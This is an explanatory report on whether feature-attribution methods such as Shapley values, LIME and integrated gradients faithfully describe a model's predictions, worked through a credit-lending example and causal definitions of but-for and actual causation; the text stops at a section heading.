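# Faithfulness of feature-attribution explanations

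## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It lists a number for each input to the model, representing that input's contribution to the prediction. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as a bad risk, an attribution might assign 2.5 points of the rating to a recent missed payment and 1.5 points to heavy use of a credit card. The attribution is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced the rating, but an unfaithful attribution can still convince the applicant and the bank.

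Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such numbers over the last decade, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), and some are now ordinary commercial tools. Among British financial firms that used AI in 2024, 81 percent used some method of explaining it, according to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary of the regulators' findings by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Shapley values, defined below, were one of the two most popular methods. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) says that lenders routinely use attributions to account for credit decisions.

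### Models, features and scores

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a number f(x), called the score. A feature is a single input, such as an applicant's income, the age of the applicant's oldest account, a word in a text, or a pixel in an image. For a classifier, the score is usually the probability that the model assigns to a given class, or a related quantity.

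The running example is a lender whose model takes in an applicant's credit record and returns a score, with higher scores meaning a higher risk of default. The lender refuses anyone whose score is above a cutoff. In practice, a loan officer may make the final decision, but this simplified version is enough to raise the problem. When a refused applicant asks why, the law in many places requires the lender to answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of India, where a lender must give the main reasons for a rejection in writing. It lists what a bank could offer: the feature that some approximation of the model ranks highest, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes afterward.

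### Models that can be read and models that cannot

Some lenders can explain a credit decision directly from their model. The traditional credit model is a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each category of each feature, and an applicant's score is the sum of the points. The reasons for a bad score are the rows that contributed most to it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) makes the general point that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

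A scorecard this simple cannot adjust the points for one feature according to the others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who uses 85 percent of the available credit. A conventional scorecard assigns that figure the same points in a fifteen-year-old file with no missed payments as in a two-year-old file with several recent ones. Many lenders would like the model to treat the two differently, and gradient-boosted trees allow this. Such a model adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, and the effect of any one feature can depend on all the others. Unlike a scorecard, it has no row of points to show the applicant.

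The lender can instead produce a post-hoc explanation, which is generated after training by a procedure separate from the model. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) contrasts this with built-in explanation, where the model produces the explanation along with the prediction. This report uses "feature attribution" to refer only to post-hoc explanations.

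In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against relying on separate explanations of opaque models for serious decisions. An explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person who receives it cannot tell which. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. A second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, but using it to explain them would wrongly attribute them to race, which is not an input to the first model.

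Rudin also disputes that lenders need opaque models. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, observe that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. Credit records are the kind of data Rudin describes, so a lender that chose boosted trees could probably have used a simpler model. But once the lender has used boosted trees to refuse someone, answering that person's question still requires explaining the model the lender used.

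Feature attributions are local explanations, which account for a single prediction, while global explanations describe how a model works across all its inputs. The two can differ. Missed payments might matter more than anything else across the lender's portfolio and have nothing to do with the refusal of someone who has never missed one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note both this and the converse, that a feature that matters in one case may be unimportant overall.

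### Contribution compared with what?

To say that a missed payment added 2.5 points to a score, one needs an idea of what the score would have been otherwise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this need to the ordinary practice of blame, in which people who blame something for an outcome implicitly compare the outcome with what happens in its absence. Most attribution methods therefore use a reference input, which many papers call a baseline. Write it r. The attribution then divides up the difference between two scores:

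φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(r)

Here φᵢ (phi) is the number the attribution assigns to feature i. A positive φᵢ means the feature raised the score relative to the reference, and a negative φᵢ means it lowered the score. An attribution whose numbers add up in this way is called additive.

For an image classifier, the usual reference is a black image. For a refused applicant, the natural reference is somebody the lender would have approved, but there are many possible choices. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo consider several in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Often the reference is an ideal applicant, with the best or nearly the best value of every feature. The median of each feature is arguably more reasonable. From the applicant's point of view, the best reference might be the nearest record that would be approved, since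 it shows the smallest change that would be enough, or the nearest such record that differs only in features the applicant can change. Their method works with any of these, and they do not choose one.

The choice of comparison group can change which feature contributes most to a score, even when the model and the applicant's record stay the same. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53 percent of the available revolving credit. When the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the delinquency contributes most to the bad score. When the comparison is limited to narrowly passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who use 27 percent of their credit on average, revolving credit use contributes most.

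### The Shapley value

Once a reference is chosen, the difference between the input's score and the reference's score has to be divided among the features. When the model is a sum of one term per feature, as a scorecard is, each feature gets the change in its own term. The division is harder when features interact, because part of the score then depends on two or more features jointly.

The most popular solution comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, and later researchers applied it to models by treating the features as the members and the score as the proceeds. The procedure starts from the reference input, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's actual values, and records how much the score changes at each switch. Because these changes depend on the order of switching, the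 procedure is repeated for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average of the changes recorded when that feature is switched.

The same thing as a formula, for a model with n features:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S ranges over every set of features that excludes i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are absent. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

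Shapley values depend on how we choose to define "absent". In the simplest version, an absent feature takes its value from the reference input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this Baseline Shapley. Nair and colleagues use it for credit refusals, and the example that follows uses it too.

Let the lender's model have two features. Feature a is 1 if the applicant has recently missed a payment and 0 otherwise. Feature b is 1 if the applicant uses most of the available credit and 0 otherwise. The score is

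f(a, b) = 2a + b + ab

The last term makes the combination worse than the two effects added together. The refused applicant has a = b = 1 and a score of 4. The reference input has a = b = 0 and a score of 0, so there are 4 points to divide.

Switching a first raises the score from 0 to 2, and then switching b raises it to 4. Switching b first raises the score from 0 to 1, and then switching a raises it to 4.

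| Order of switching | Movement at a | Movement at b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| b, then a | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The missed payment gets 2.5 and the heavy use of credit gets 1.5. The terms 2a and b belong to one feature each, and each feature gets half of the extra point from ab. This even split comes from averaging over both orders, not from the model itself. Nair and colleagues derive the general result for models of this form.

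Changing the reference changes the attributions here too. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who also missed a payment but uses little credit, so that a = 1 and b = 0. That person's score is 2, which leaves 2 points to divide. Feature a is the same for both people, so it gets 0 and feature b gets both points.

With two features, the lender runs the model four times. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. For more features, software samples some of the orders or uses the structure of particular models, and tree ensembles have an efficient exact algorithm. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known family of such tools.

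### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that simple model are the attribution.

Suppose LIME explains the lender's two-feature model using all four combinations of a and b, with weight 1 for the applicant's actual record, ½ for each record that differs from it in one feature, and ¼ for the record that differs in both. The best-fitting linear model has coefficients of about 2.67 for a and 1.67 for b. Their sum is 4.33, slightly more than the 4-point difference between the applicant and the reference, because a linear model cannot reproduce the ab term exactly. Other weights would give other coefficients. Lundberg and Lee worked out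 the weights for which this kind of regression returns the Shapley values.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, moves in a straight line from the reference to the input and adds up the model's slope with respect to each feature along the way. Each total is then multiplied by the distance that the feature travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ dt

If a and b can take values between 0 and 1, the slope of the lender's score in a is 2 + b. This slope rises steadily from 2 to 3 along the line, so a gets the average, 2.5. Similarly, b gets 1.5. These results match the Shapley values in this example, but the two methods can disagree. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley value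 assigns ½ to each. They consider it somewhat subjective which result to prefer. Integrated gradients also works only on models with usable slopes. Neural networks have them, but the output of a tree ensemble moves in steps, so the lender with boosted trees cannot use the method.

### What the numbers are about

All of these numbers describe the model. They do not measure how much information a feature gives about the real risk of default. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that credit use may add little information once the lender knows an applicant's payment history, even when credit use contributes heavily to the model's score. The numbers are also not advice, because a past delinquency may account for most of a refusal and the applicant can do nothing to remove it.

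A refusal letter normally names a few reasons and omits the numbers. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe that the usual way to pick these reasons is to keep the features with the highest attribution values. If the lender in the example names only one reason, the applicant will read about either a missed payment or heavy use of credit, depending on the reference.

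Rudin's complaint about inaccurate copies applies to LIME, which fits a second model whose error can be measured. It is harder to apply to the Shapley values in the example, which are computed entirely from differences between scores that the lender's own model returned. The arithmetic is correct for both references, yet the missed payment gets 2.5 points with one and none with the other. This leaves open what would make either number true or false of the model.

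## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

The usual definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on natural language processing (NLP). Under this definition, a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Lyu and colleagues adopt this wording in their survey of more than 110 explanation methods, but call it a loose description. They observe that researchers tend to define faithfulness ad hoc, through whichever test they use. Shanklin and colleagues instead describe faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behavior for a particular input. An explanation can meet one definition and fail the other, because two models can behave identically but compute their outputs differently.

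### Convincing explanations and accurate models

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case here, because the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

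Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but meaningless to any audience. Alternatively, one could ask people which features they would rely on themselves, then present their answer to them as the explanation of the model. They would find it entirely convincing, even though nobody had examined the model.

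People cannot judge faithfulness by whether an explanation looks right. Suppose an attribution for a model that classifies movie reviews gives most of the credit to "the" and "a", and very little to "awesome". The attribution may be wrong, or the model may depend on those words because of a quirk in its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human ratings of explanations from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude tests that rely on human-provided correct answers, since a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

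An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

Experimental evidence also indicates that plausible explanations can hide what a model does. Some researchers treat a network's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, as a measure of each word's importance. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still relying on gender. Anyone who took the weights as an explanation would have concluded that the model had no gender bias.

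Faithfulness is also different from the model's accuracy, because an explanation can correctly show what a model relies on even when the model relies on the wrong things. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that drove the output, flagged some regions that had nothing to do with disease, including the laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the networks relied on the markers. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative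 images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

Oh and Jin argue that even if a model predicted every outcome correctly, a faithful explanation of the model might not explain why those outcomes happen. The explanation would describe how the model reaches its predictions, but the outcomes might have different causes. For example, a lender that truthfully attributes a refusal to a missed payment has not shown that missed payments cause defaults.

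### Three assumptions about reasoning

To apply the definition, one has to decide when two reasoning processes are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in the literature, which they set out without endorsing:

- The model assumption: two models reason in the same way exactly when they make the same predictions.
- The prediction assumption: a model's reasoning on two similar inputs is similar exactly when its decisions are similar.
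- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

The lender's model from the previous section, f(a, b) = 2a + b + ab, violates the linearity assumption. Heavy use of credit adds one point to an applicant's score if they have no missed payment and two points if they have one, so no single number for credit use can represent both effects. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that attributions can be faithful under certain circumstances.

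The prediction assumption would make stability a requirement of faithfulness, so a method that explains two similar inputs with similar outputs differently would be unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues reject this. A model could recognize two nearly identical pictures of a cat, one by the shape of the body and the other by the shape of the ears. Or suppose a lender's decision tree refuses anyone whose oldest account is less than 24 months old, and judges everyone else by credit use. Two applicants who both use most of their credit, with accounts 23 and 24 months old, are both refused. Paying down the balance would have helped the applicant with the older account but not the other, so a faithful explanation has to treat these near-identical records differently. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) similarly argues that when a model's output changes abruptly, the explanation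 should too, if it is meant to describe the model rather than what users expect of it.

Judging an explanation by how well it reproduces the model's outputs relies on the model assumption. Many explanations are simpler substitute models, and a substitute's fidelity is the rate at which it agrees with the original. Potyka and colleagues describe a case in which high fidelity is misleading. Most people from a certain ethnic group in a lender's data have low incomes, and the model has learned to give everyone from that group a low credit score. A substitute that uses income and ignores ethnicity may match the model well, and the lender would then wrongly conclude that the model was unbiased.

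Suppose there are 100 applicants, 20 of them from the group. The model refuses those 20 and approves the other 80. If 18 of the 20 have low incomes, and so do 4 of the other 80, then a substitute that refuses everyone with a low income matches the model's decision on 94 of the 100 applicants. But income is not the reason for any of the model's refusals, including the 18 that the substitute predicts correctly. The lender could find this out by changing the ethnicity on a record, leaving the income alone and running the model again.

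Rudin's re-arrest example showed the opposite mistake, and she believes the news organization ProPublica made it when analyzing COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not take race as an input. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built high-fidelity explanations that concealed a model's biases, and showed in a study with domain experts that such explanations can lead people to trust a model they should not.

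Disagreement with the model's outputs is therefore evidence against a substitute, but agreement on the available data does not show that the substitute produces its outputs for the same reasons. Agreement on every possible input would be much stronger evidence. A substitute that ignored ethnicity could not agree on every input, because the model would score some pairs of records differently even though they differed only in ethnicity. But even complete agreement would not show that the two models compute their outputs in the same way.

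### Behavior and internal computation

The lender might use either of two small neural networks. Each has one hidden unit, an intermediate value that the network computes before its score. The combination network's hidden unit, h, is positive when an applicant has both problems, and the clean-record network's hidden unit, k, is positive when an applicant has neither.

Combination network: h = max(0, a + b − 1), score = 2a + b + h

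Clean-record network: k = max(0, 1 − a − b), score = 3a + 2b − 1 + k

| Missed payment (a) | Heavy credit use (b) | h | k | Score from either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The lender's original model gives these same scores. The two networks also give the same score for all other values of a and b, including fractions, because max(0, z) equals z + max(0, −z). Their Shapley values are therefore also the same, 2.5 for the missed payment and 1.5 for the heavy use of credit.

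Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that part of the score came from a unit that detects the combination of the two problems. This is true of the combination network but false of the clean-record network, whose hidden unit is at zero for this applicant. An engineer could confirm the difference by forcing the hidden unit to zero in each network. The applicant's score would fall from 4 to 3 in the combination network and stay at 4 in the clean-record network.

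Larger systems can differ in the same way. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes a network with feedback loops and a simple one-way chain that give the same output at a given delay for every input. Recording only the input and the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run, but recording from inside would.

A faithful explanation might have to be true only of the model's input-output behavior, or also of the steps in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who study explanations of neural networks' internal mechanisms, call these standards behavioral and explanatory faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Under explanatory faithfulness, the stricter standard, the explanation must supply its own intermediate values, which must closely match those in each layer of the network over a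 given set of inputs.

The model assumption merges the two standards, since it implies that the combination network and the clean-record network reach their outputs in the same way. Lyu and colleagues object that sorting algorithms all return the same sorted list but use quite different procedures. For the same reason, they reject Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that attribution methods give identical attributions to models with identical outputs. The objection is sound if an explanation is about the procedure, but the requirement is right if it is about behavior, because models with identical outputs behave identically.

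Researchers who study language models disagree over which standard should be called faithfulness. Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and a common test is to edit the input and see whether the answer and the explanation change together. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. The answer and the explanation might come from different parts of the network, and comparing outputs would not show this.

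*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) uses edits to the input to test whether an explanation reflects the model's decision-making. In one example, a model judges whether a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage supports the claim that the horses are scrawny. Inserting the word "joyous" before "horses" moved 70 percentage points of probability between the possible answers, and the model's new explanation mentioned the word. The edit shows that the word affected the prediction, regardless of how the effect passed through the network. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and defines faithfulness itself in terms of behavior, so that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

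Feature attributions should be judged by the behavioral standard. An attribution assigns a number to each input and does not describe intermediate steps, so it cannot meet the internal standard and is not meant to. An engineer repairing a network may need to know about h and k, but a refused applicant asking how the missed payment affected the score does not, because the answer is the same for both networks.

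### Would a perfect explanation be the model itself?

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is meant to replicate most of the original model's behavior. Her argument that a perfect explanation could replace the original depends on this definition. If the copy were perfect, the original would already have been interpretable, so an explanation of a truly opaque model must differ from it on some inputs. If the explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Someone who cannot tell which ones are wrong has no reason to trust any particular explanation, or the model it explains.

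The argument works for explanations that fit Rudin's definition, but many explanations do not try to replicate the model. "Without the missed payment, this applicant's score would have been 1 instead of 4" is true of the lender's model, which has hundreds of features, but it leaves out nearly everything about that model and could not replace it. An explanation made up of such statements is incomplete but not false.

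Rudin also objects that a true explanation can leave out so much that it is useless, and this reply does not address that objection. She shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Both may correctly locate the relevant pixels, but neither explains why the network would choose one label over the other.

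Some philosophers also defend explanations that are partly false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares substitute models to idealized scientific models, which misrepresent their subject but still help people understand it. For example, the ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. Fleisher concludes that an explanation need not agree perfectly with the original model or use a similar algorithm.

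Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the comparison but asks which distortions are harmless. The gas law can legitimately ignore interactions between particles at low pressure and high temperature, because they make almost no difference to the relation it describes. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution, which simplified computation by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometers. The assumption shifted blame from highways to farms and was later removed. Sullivan judges that the leading feature-importance methods often fail this test. An attribution is meant to divide credit among features, so a distortion that moves credit from one feature to another is much more like the nitrogen model's assumption than the gas law's.

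Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that explanations are approximations and will deviate from the model on some inputs, but unlike her, they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness. Researchers kept finding counterexamples and declaring one method after another unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely because no method could be faithful on every input. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn." A method might still be faithful enough for some models and tasks but not others, for some regions of the input space, or even for single inputs.

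Rudin's 90 percent figure is an example of why the choice between these matters. An average over all applicants may be enough for a bank that wants a general picture of its model. But a refused applicant could be in the other 10 percent, so that person needs a measure of how faithful the explanation is for their own record.

### What people take an explanation to assert

An accurate explanation can also mislead people if they take it to mean something else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate this with systems that classify a text in two steps. A selector picks out some of the words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received no other input.

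Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system in which a selector passes words from a review to a predictor. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also learned to imitate the reasons people give, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but passes on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same verdict. If the film had been about Hawaii, the verdict would have been positive. Although the predictor received only "disappointed", a reader will wrongly take that word to be the reason for the verdict.

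The selector could also encode its decision in the positions of the highlighted words alone. To test whether this was possible in real systems, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decision from only those positions. On news articles in four categories, the classifier was right 35 to 42 percent of the time for three systems, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They acknowledge that this shows only that the predictors could have used the positions, not that they did.

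Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is "vague and incomplete" as a requirement, a criticism that Shanklin and colleagues later developed into a general account of why tests of faithfulness disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation should also be aligned, meaning that the model behaves as people infer from the explanation. Alignment differs from plausibility because a reader can be right about the model's reasons and still think they are terrible. They also propose a system that meets this requirement. It classifies the full text, then looks for words that lead to the same classification by themselves. The reader can take those words as evidence for the classification, but not as a list of everything that influenced it.

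Attributions can be misread in the same way. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that heavy use of credit contributed 1.5 of the 4 points. The applicant may well infer that paying down the balance would have secured the loan. Without the heavy use, the score would have been 2, so the applicant is right if the lender refuses everyone above 2.5 but wrong if it refuses everyone above 1.5. The score and both attributions are the same in either case.

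## When an input counts as a cause of a prediction

A refused applicant who reads that heavy use of credit contributed 1.5 points will probably want to know whether it caused the refusal. Causal questions about people are hard to settle, but anyone who can run a model can settle many such questions about it by experiment.

### Experiments on a model

One can test whether a feature caused a prediction by intervening on it, which means changing its value, leaving the other features as they are, and running the model again. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that this makes causes easier to find in a computer system than in nature, because the experimenter can see directly what the system would have decided with different inputs. Researchers who study people cannot observe how the same borrower's life would have gone without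 a missed payment, so they compare groups instead, ideally after assigning the members at random. Random assignment is sometimes unethical, as it would be in a study that required some people to take up smoking.

*Causality in Model Explanations and in the Real World*, an article by Fiddler Labs, which sells model-monitoring tools, applies this to a credit model that relies on zip code but not on income. The case is similar to that of the model that scored people by ethnicity. The prediction changes when only the zip code is changed, but not when only the income is. Some of the altered records may not describe a realistic applicant, and researchers disagree about whether that matters. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend filling in dropped features without regard to the known ones.

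If an intervention on a feature changes the output, the output depends on that feature. An intervention that has no effect doesn't rule out dependence, because setting the feature to another value might have changed the output. For example, raising an applicant's income from 30,000 to 40,000 might not reverse a refusal, even though raising it to 60,000 would.

### Causes of the prediction and causes of the outcome

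These experiments show what causes the prediction, which may differ from what causes the predicted event. Fiddler Labs notes that a zip code can affect a credit model's prediction without being a cause in the underlying task. If the lender's model penalizes a certain zip code, replacing it on the application improves the score but doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay. Conversely, losing a job can cause a default, but it can't affect the prediction if none of the model's features reflects it.

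Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, studied when the two coincide. For a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define the model intervention effect as

P(y | Xᵢ = 1, other features fixed) − P(y | Xᵢ = 0, other features fixed)

where y is the predicted outcome and the model supplies both probabilities. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales can have a large effect of this kind, although ice cream drowns nobody. They prove that the average effect over a dataset is nonzero for exactly the direct causes of the real outcome if several conditions hold. The model must reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data precisely, and the patterns of independence in the data must match the real causal structure. There must also be no unobserved variables, and no feature may be an effect of the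 outcome.

Some causes can go unobserved if a recorded feature can stand in for them, though this produces occasional false positives. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the causal reading is impossible if a direct cause of the outcome has no cause or effect among the recorded features. This will usually rule out a causal reading of credit data, since a sudden illness can lead to default without leaving any earlier trace in a credit record.

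Applicants often want to know instead how the decision would change if they took some action. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, describes a system that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 falls short. With savings held fixed, the income would have to exceed 100,000. But in this example people save 30 percent of their income on top of an initial deposit, so a raise would also increase the applicant's savings, and an income just above 85,000 would be enough. Changing only the income input to the model gives the 100,000 threshold. To find the 85,000 threshold, the lender needs a causal model of the applicant's finances, which it is unlikely to have. Beckers therefore regards feature attributions as suitable for explaining the model's behavior but not for guiding action.

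### But-for dependence under two rules

A prediction has but-for dependence on a feature if changing that feature alone would have changed the output. The name comes from the law, where but-for dependence is the standard test of whether one event caused another, as Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

One lender refuses anyone with arrears or a bankruptcy on record (the OR rule), and another refuses only people who have both (the AND rule). Both lenders refuse an applicant with arrears and a bankruptcy.

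Under the OR rule, either the arrears or the bankruptcy is enough for a refusal, so clearing only one would not change the decision, and neither feature passes the but-for test. Under the AND rule, clearing either one would bring approval, so both pass. Halpern makes the same distinction with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. In one version, either alone would have burned the forest down, and in the other, the fire needed both.

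Shapley values do not show this difference. Here a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the reference is a clean record.

| Order of switching | OR: arrears | OR: bankruptcy | AND: arrears | AND: bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears, then bankruptcy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bankruptcy, then arrears | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Under the OR rule, the problem that comes first gets all the credit, and under the AND rule, the problem that completes the pair gets it. Averaged over both orders, each problem gets ½ under either rule. Fixing one problem would change the decision under the AND rule but not under the OR rule, so an applicant who receives "arrears ½, bankruptcy ½" can't tell from those numbers whether fixing one would help.

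Any additive method that gives interchangeable features equal credit must return ½ and ½ in both cases, whether or not it averages over orders. This is because the two features are interchangeable under both rules and their credits must add up to 1. We can distinguish the rules by running the model twice more, once without each feature. Removing one feature changes the output by 0 under the OR rule and by 1 under the AND rule. But these changes add up to 0 and 2 rather than 1, so they cannot serve as an additive attribution.

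Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same complaint about importance weights in general. If income and loan amount have the two largest weights in a credit refusal, the applicant still does not know whether changing one would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would not be enough. They prefer to explain a decision by a set of inputs whose change reverses it, where changing only part of the set would not. The OR lender would then have one explanation containing both problems, and the AND lender would have two explanations with one problem in each.

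### Actual causation

Under a but-for test of causation, nothing in the applicant's record caused the OR lender's refusal, even though a clean record would have brought approval. Most people would find this odd. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, give the example of grass wetted by rain and a sprinkler at the same time. They count both as causes, although either alone would have wet the grass.

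Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 that handles such cases. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. The definition describes a situation using variables and equations that determine some variables from others. Here the variables are the two features and the decision, and the lender's rule is the equation for the decision. In every version, the cause and the effect must both have happened, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. The versions differ in how they relax the but-for test.

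The original definition allows us to run the test while supposing that other variables have certain values, even if they don't. If we suppose the applicant had no bankruptcy, the OR lender would refuse with the arrears and approve without them, so the arrears are a cause of the refusal. By the same reasoning, the bankruptcy is also a cause. To avoid counting too many things as causes, the definition also requires that, with the candidate cause in place, the effect still occurs under the supposition, even if other variables on the causal route return to their actual values.

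The modified definition allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values, but several features can form a cause together. Holding the bankruptcy at its actual value does not make the arrears a cause, because the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal. If both features change, the lender approves, so the pair is the cause and each feature is only part of it. Under the AND rule, each feature is a cause in all three versions of the definition, because Halpern proves that a single feature that passes the but-for test always qualifies.

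Halpern sees merit in both answers to the OR rule. Calling each feature a cause matches ordinary speech, while the modified definition can distinguish the OR rule from the AND rule. Halpern also says that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition correct, and instead tries to show that the modified one is useful.

One reason for revising the original definition is that it counts too many things as causes. In an example adapted from Halpern, a lender refuses anyone who has a bankruptcy, and also anyone who has arrears and wants a large loan. An applicant with a bankruptcy and arrears asks for a small loan and is refused. The arrears played no part in the refusal, since the rule about arrears applies only to large loans. But the original definition counts them as a cause, because they would have made the difference if the loan had been large and there had been no bankruptcy. Both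 later versions exclude them. A lender that used the original definition could tell the applicant about a problem that was irrelevant to the decision.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which intermediate steps the causal model includes. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. People regard her throw as the cause, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Halpern counts her throw as a cause by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If "Billy's rock hits" is held at its actual value, false, the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw.

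A lender could implement the OR rule with a similar program that checks for bankruptcy first and looks at arrears only if it finds none. If the causal model includes a variable for the result of each check, the modified definition makes the bankruptcy the sole cause. Without those variables, the two features have equal status. The first model represents the program's internal computation, and the second represents only its behavior. An attribution also describes only behavior, so it can reasonably ignore the order of the checks. The order makes no difference to the applicant either, who would still have been refused because of the arrears after clearing the bankruptcy.

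### Causes and explanations of classifiers

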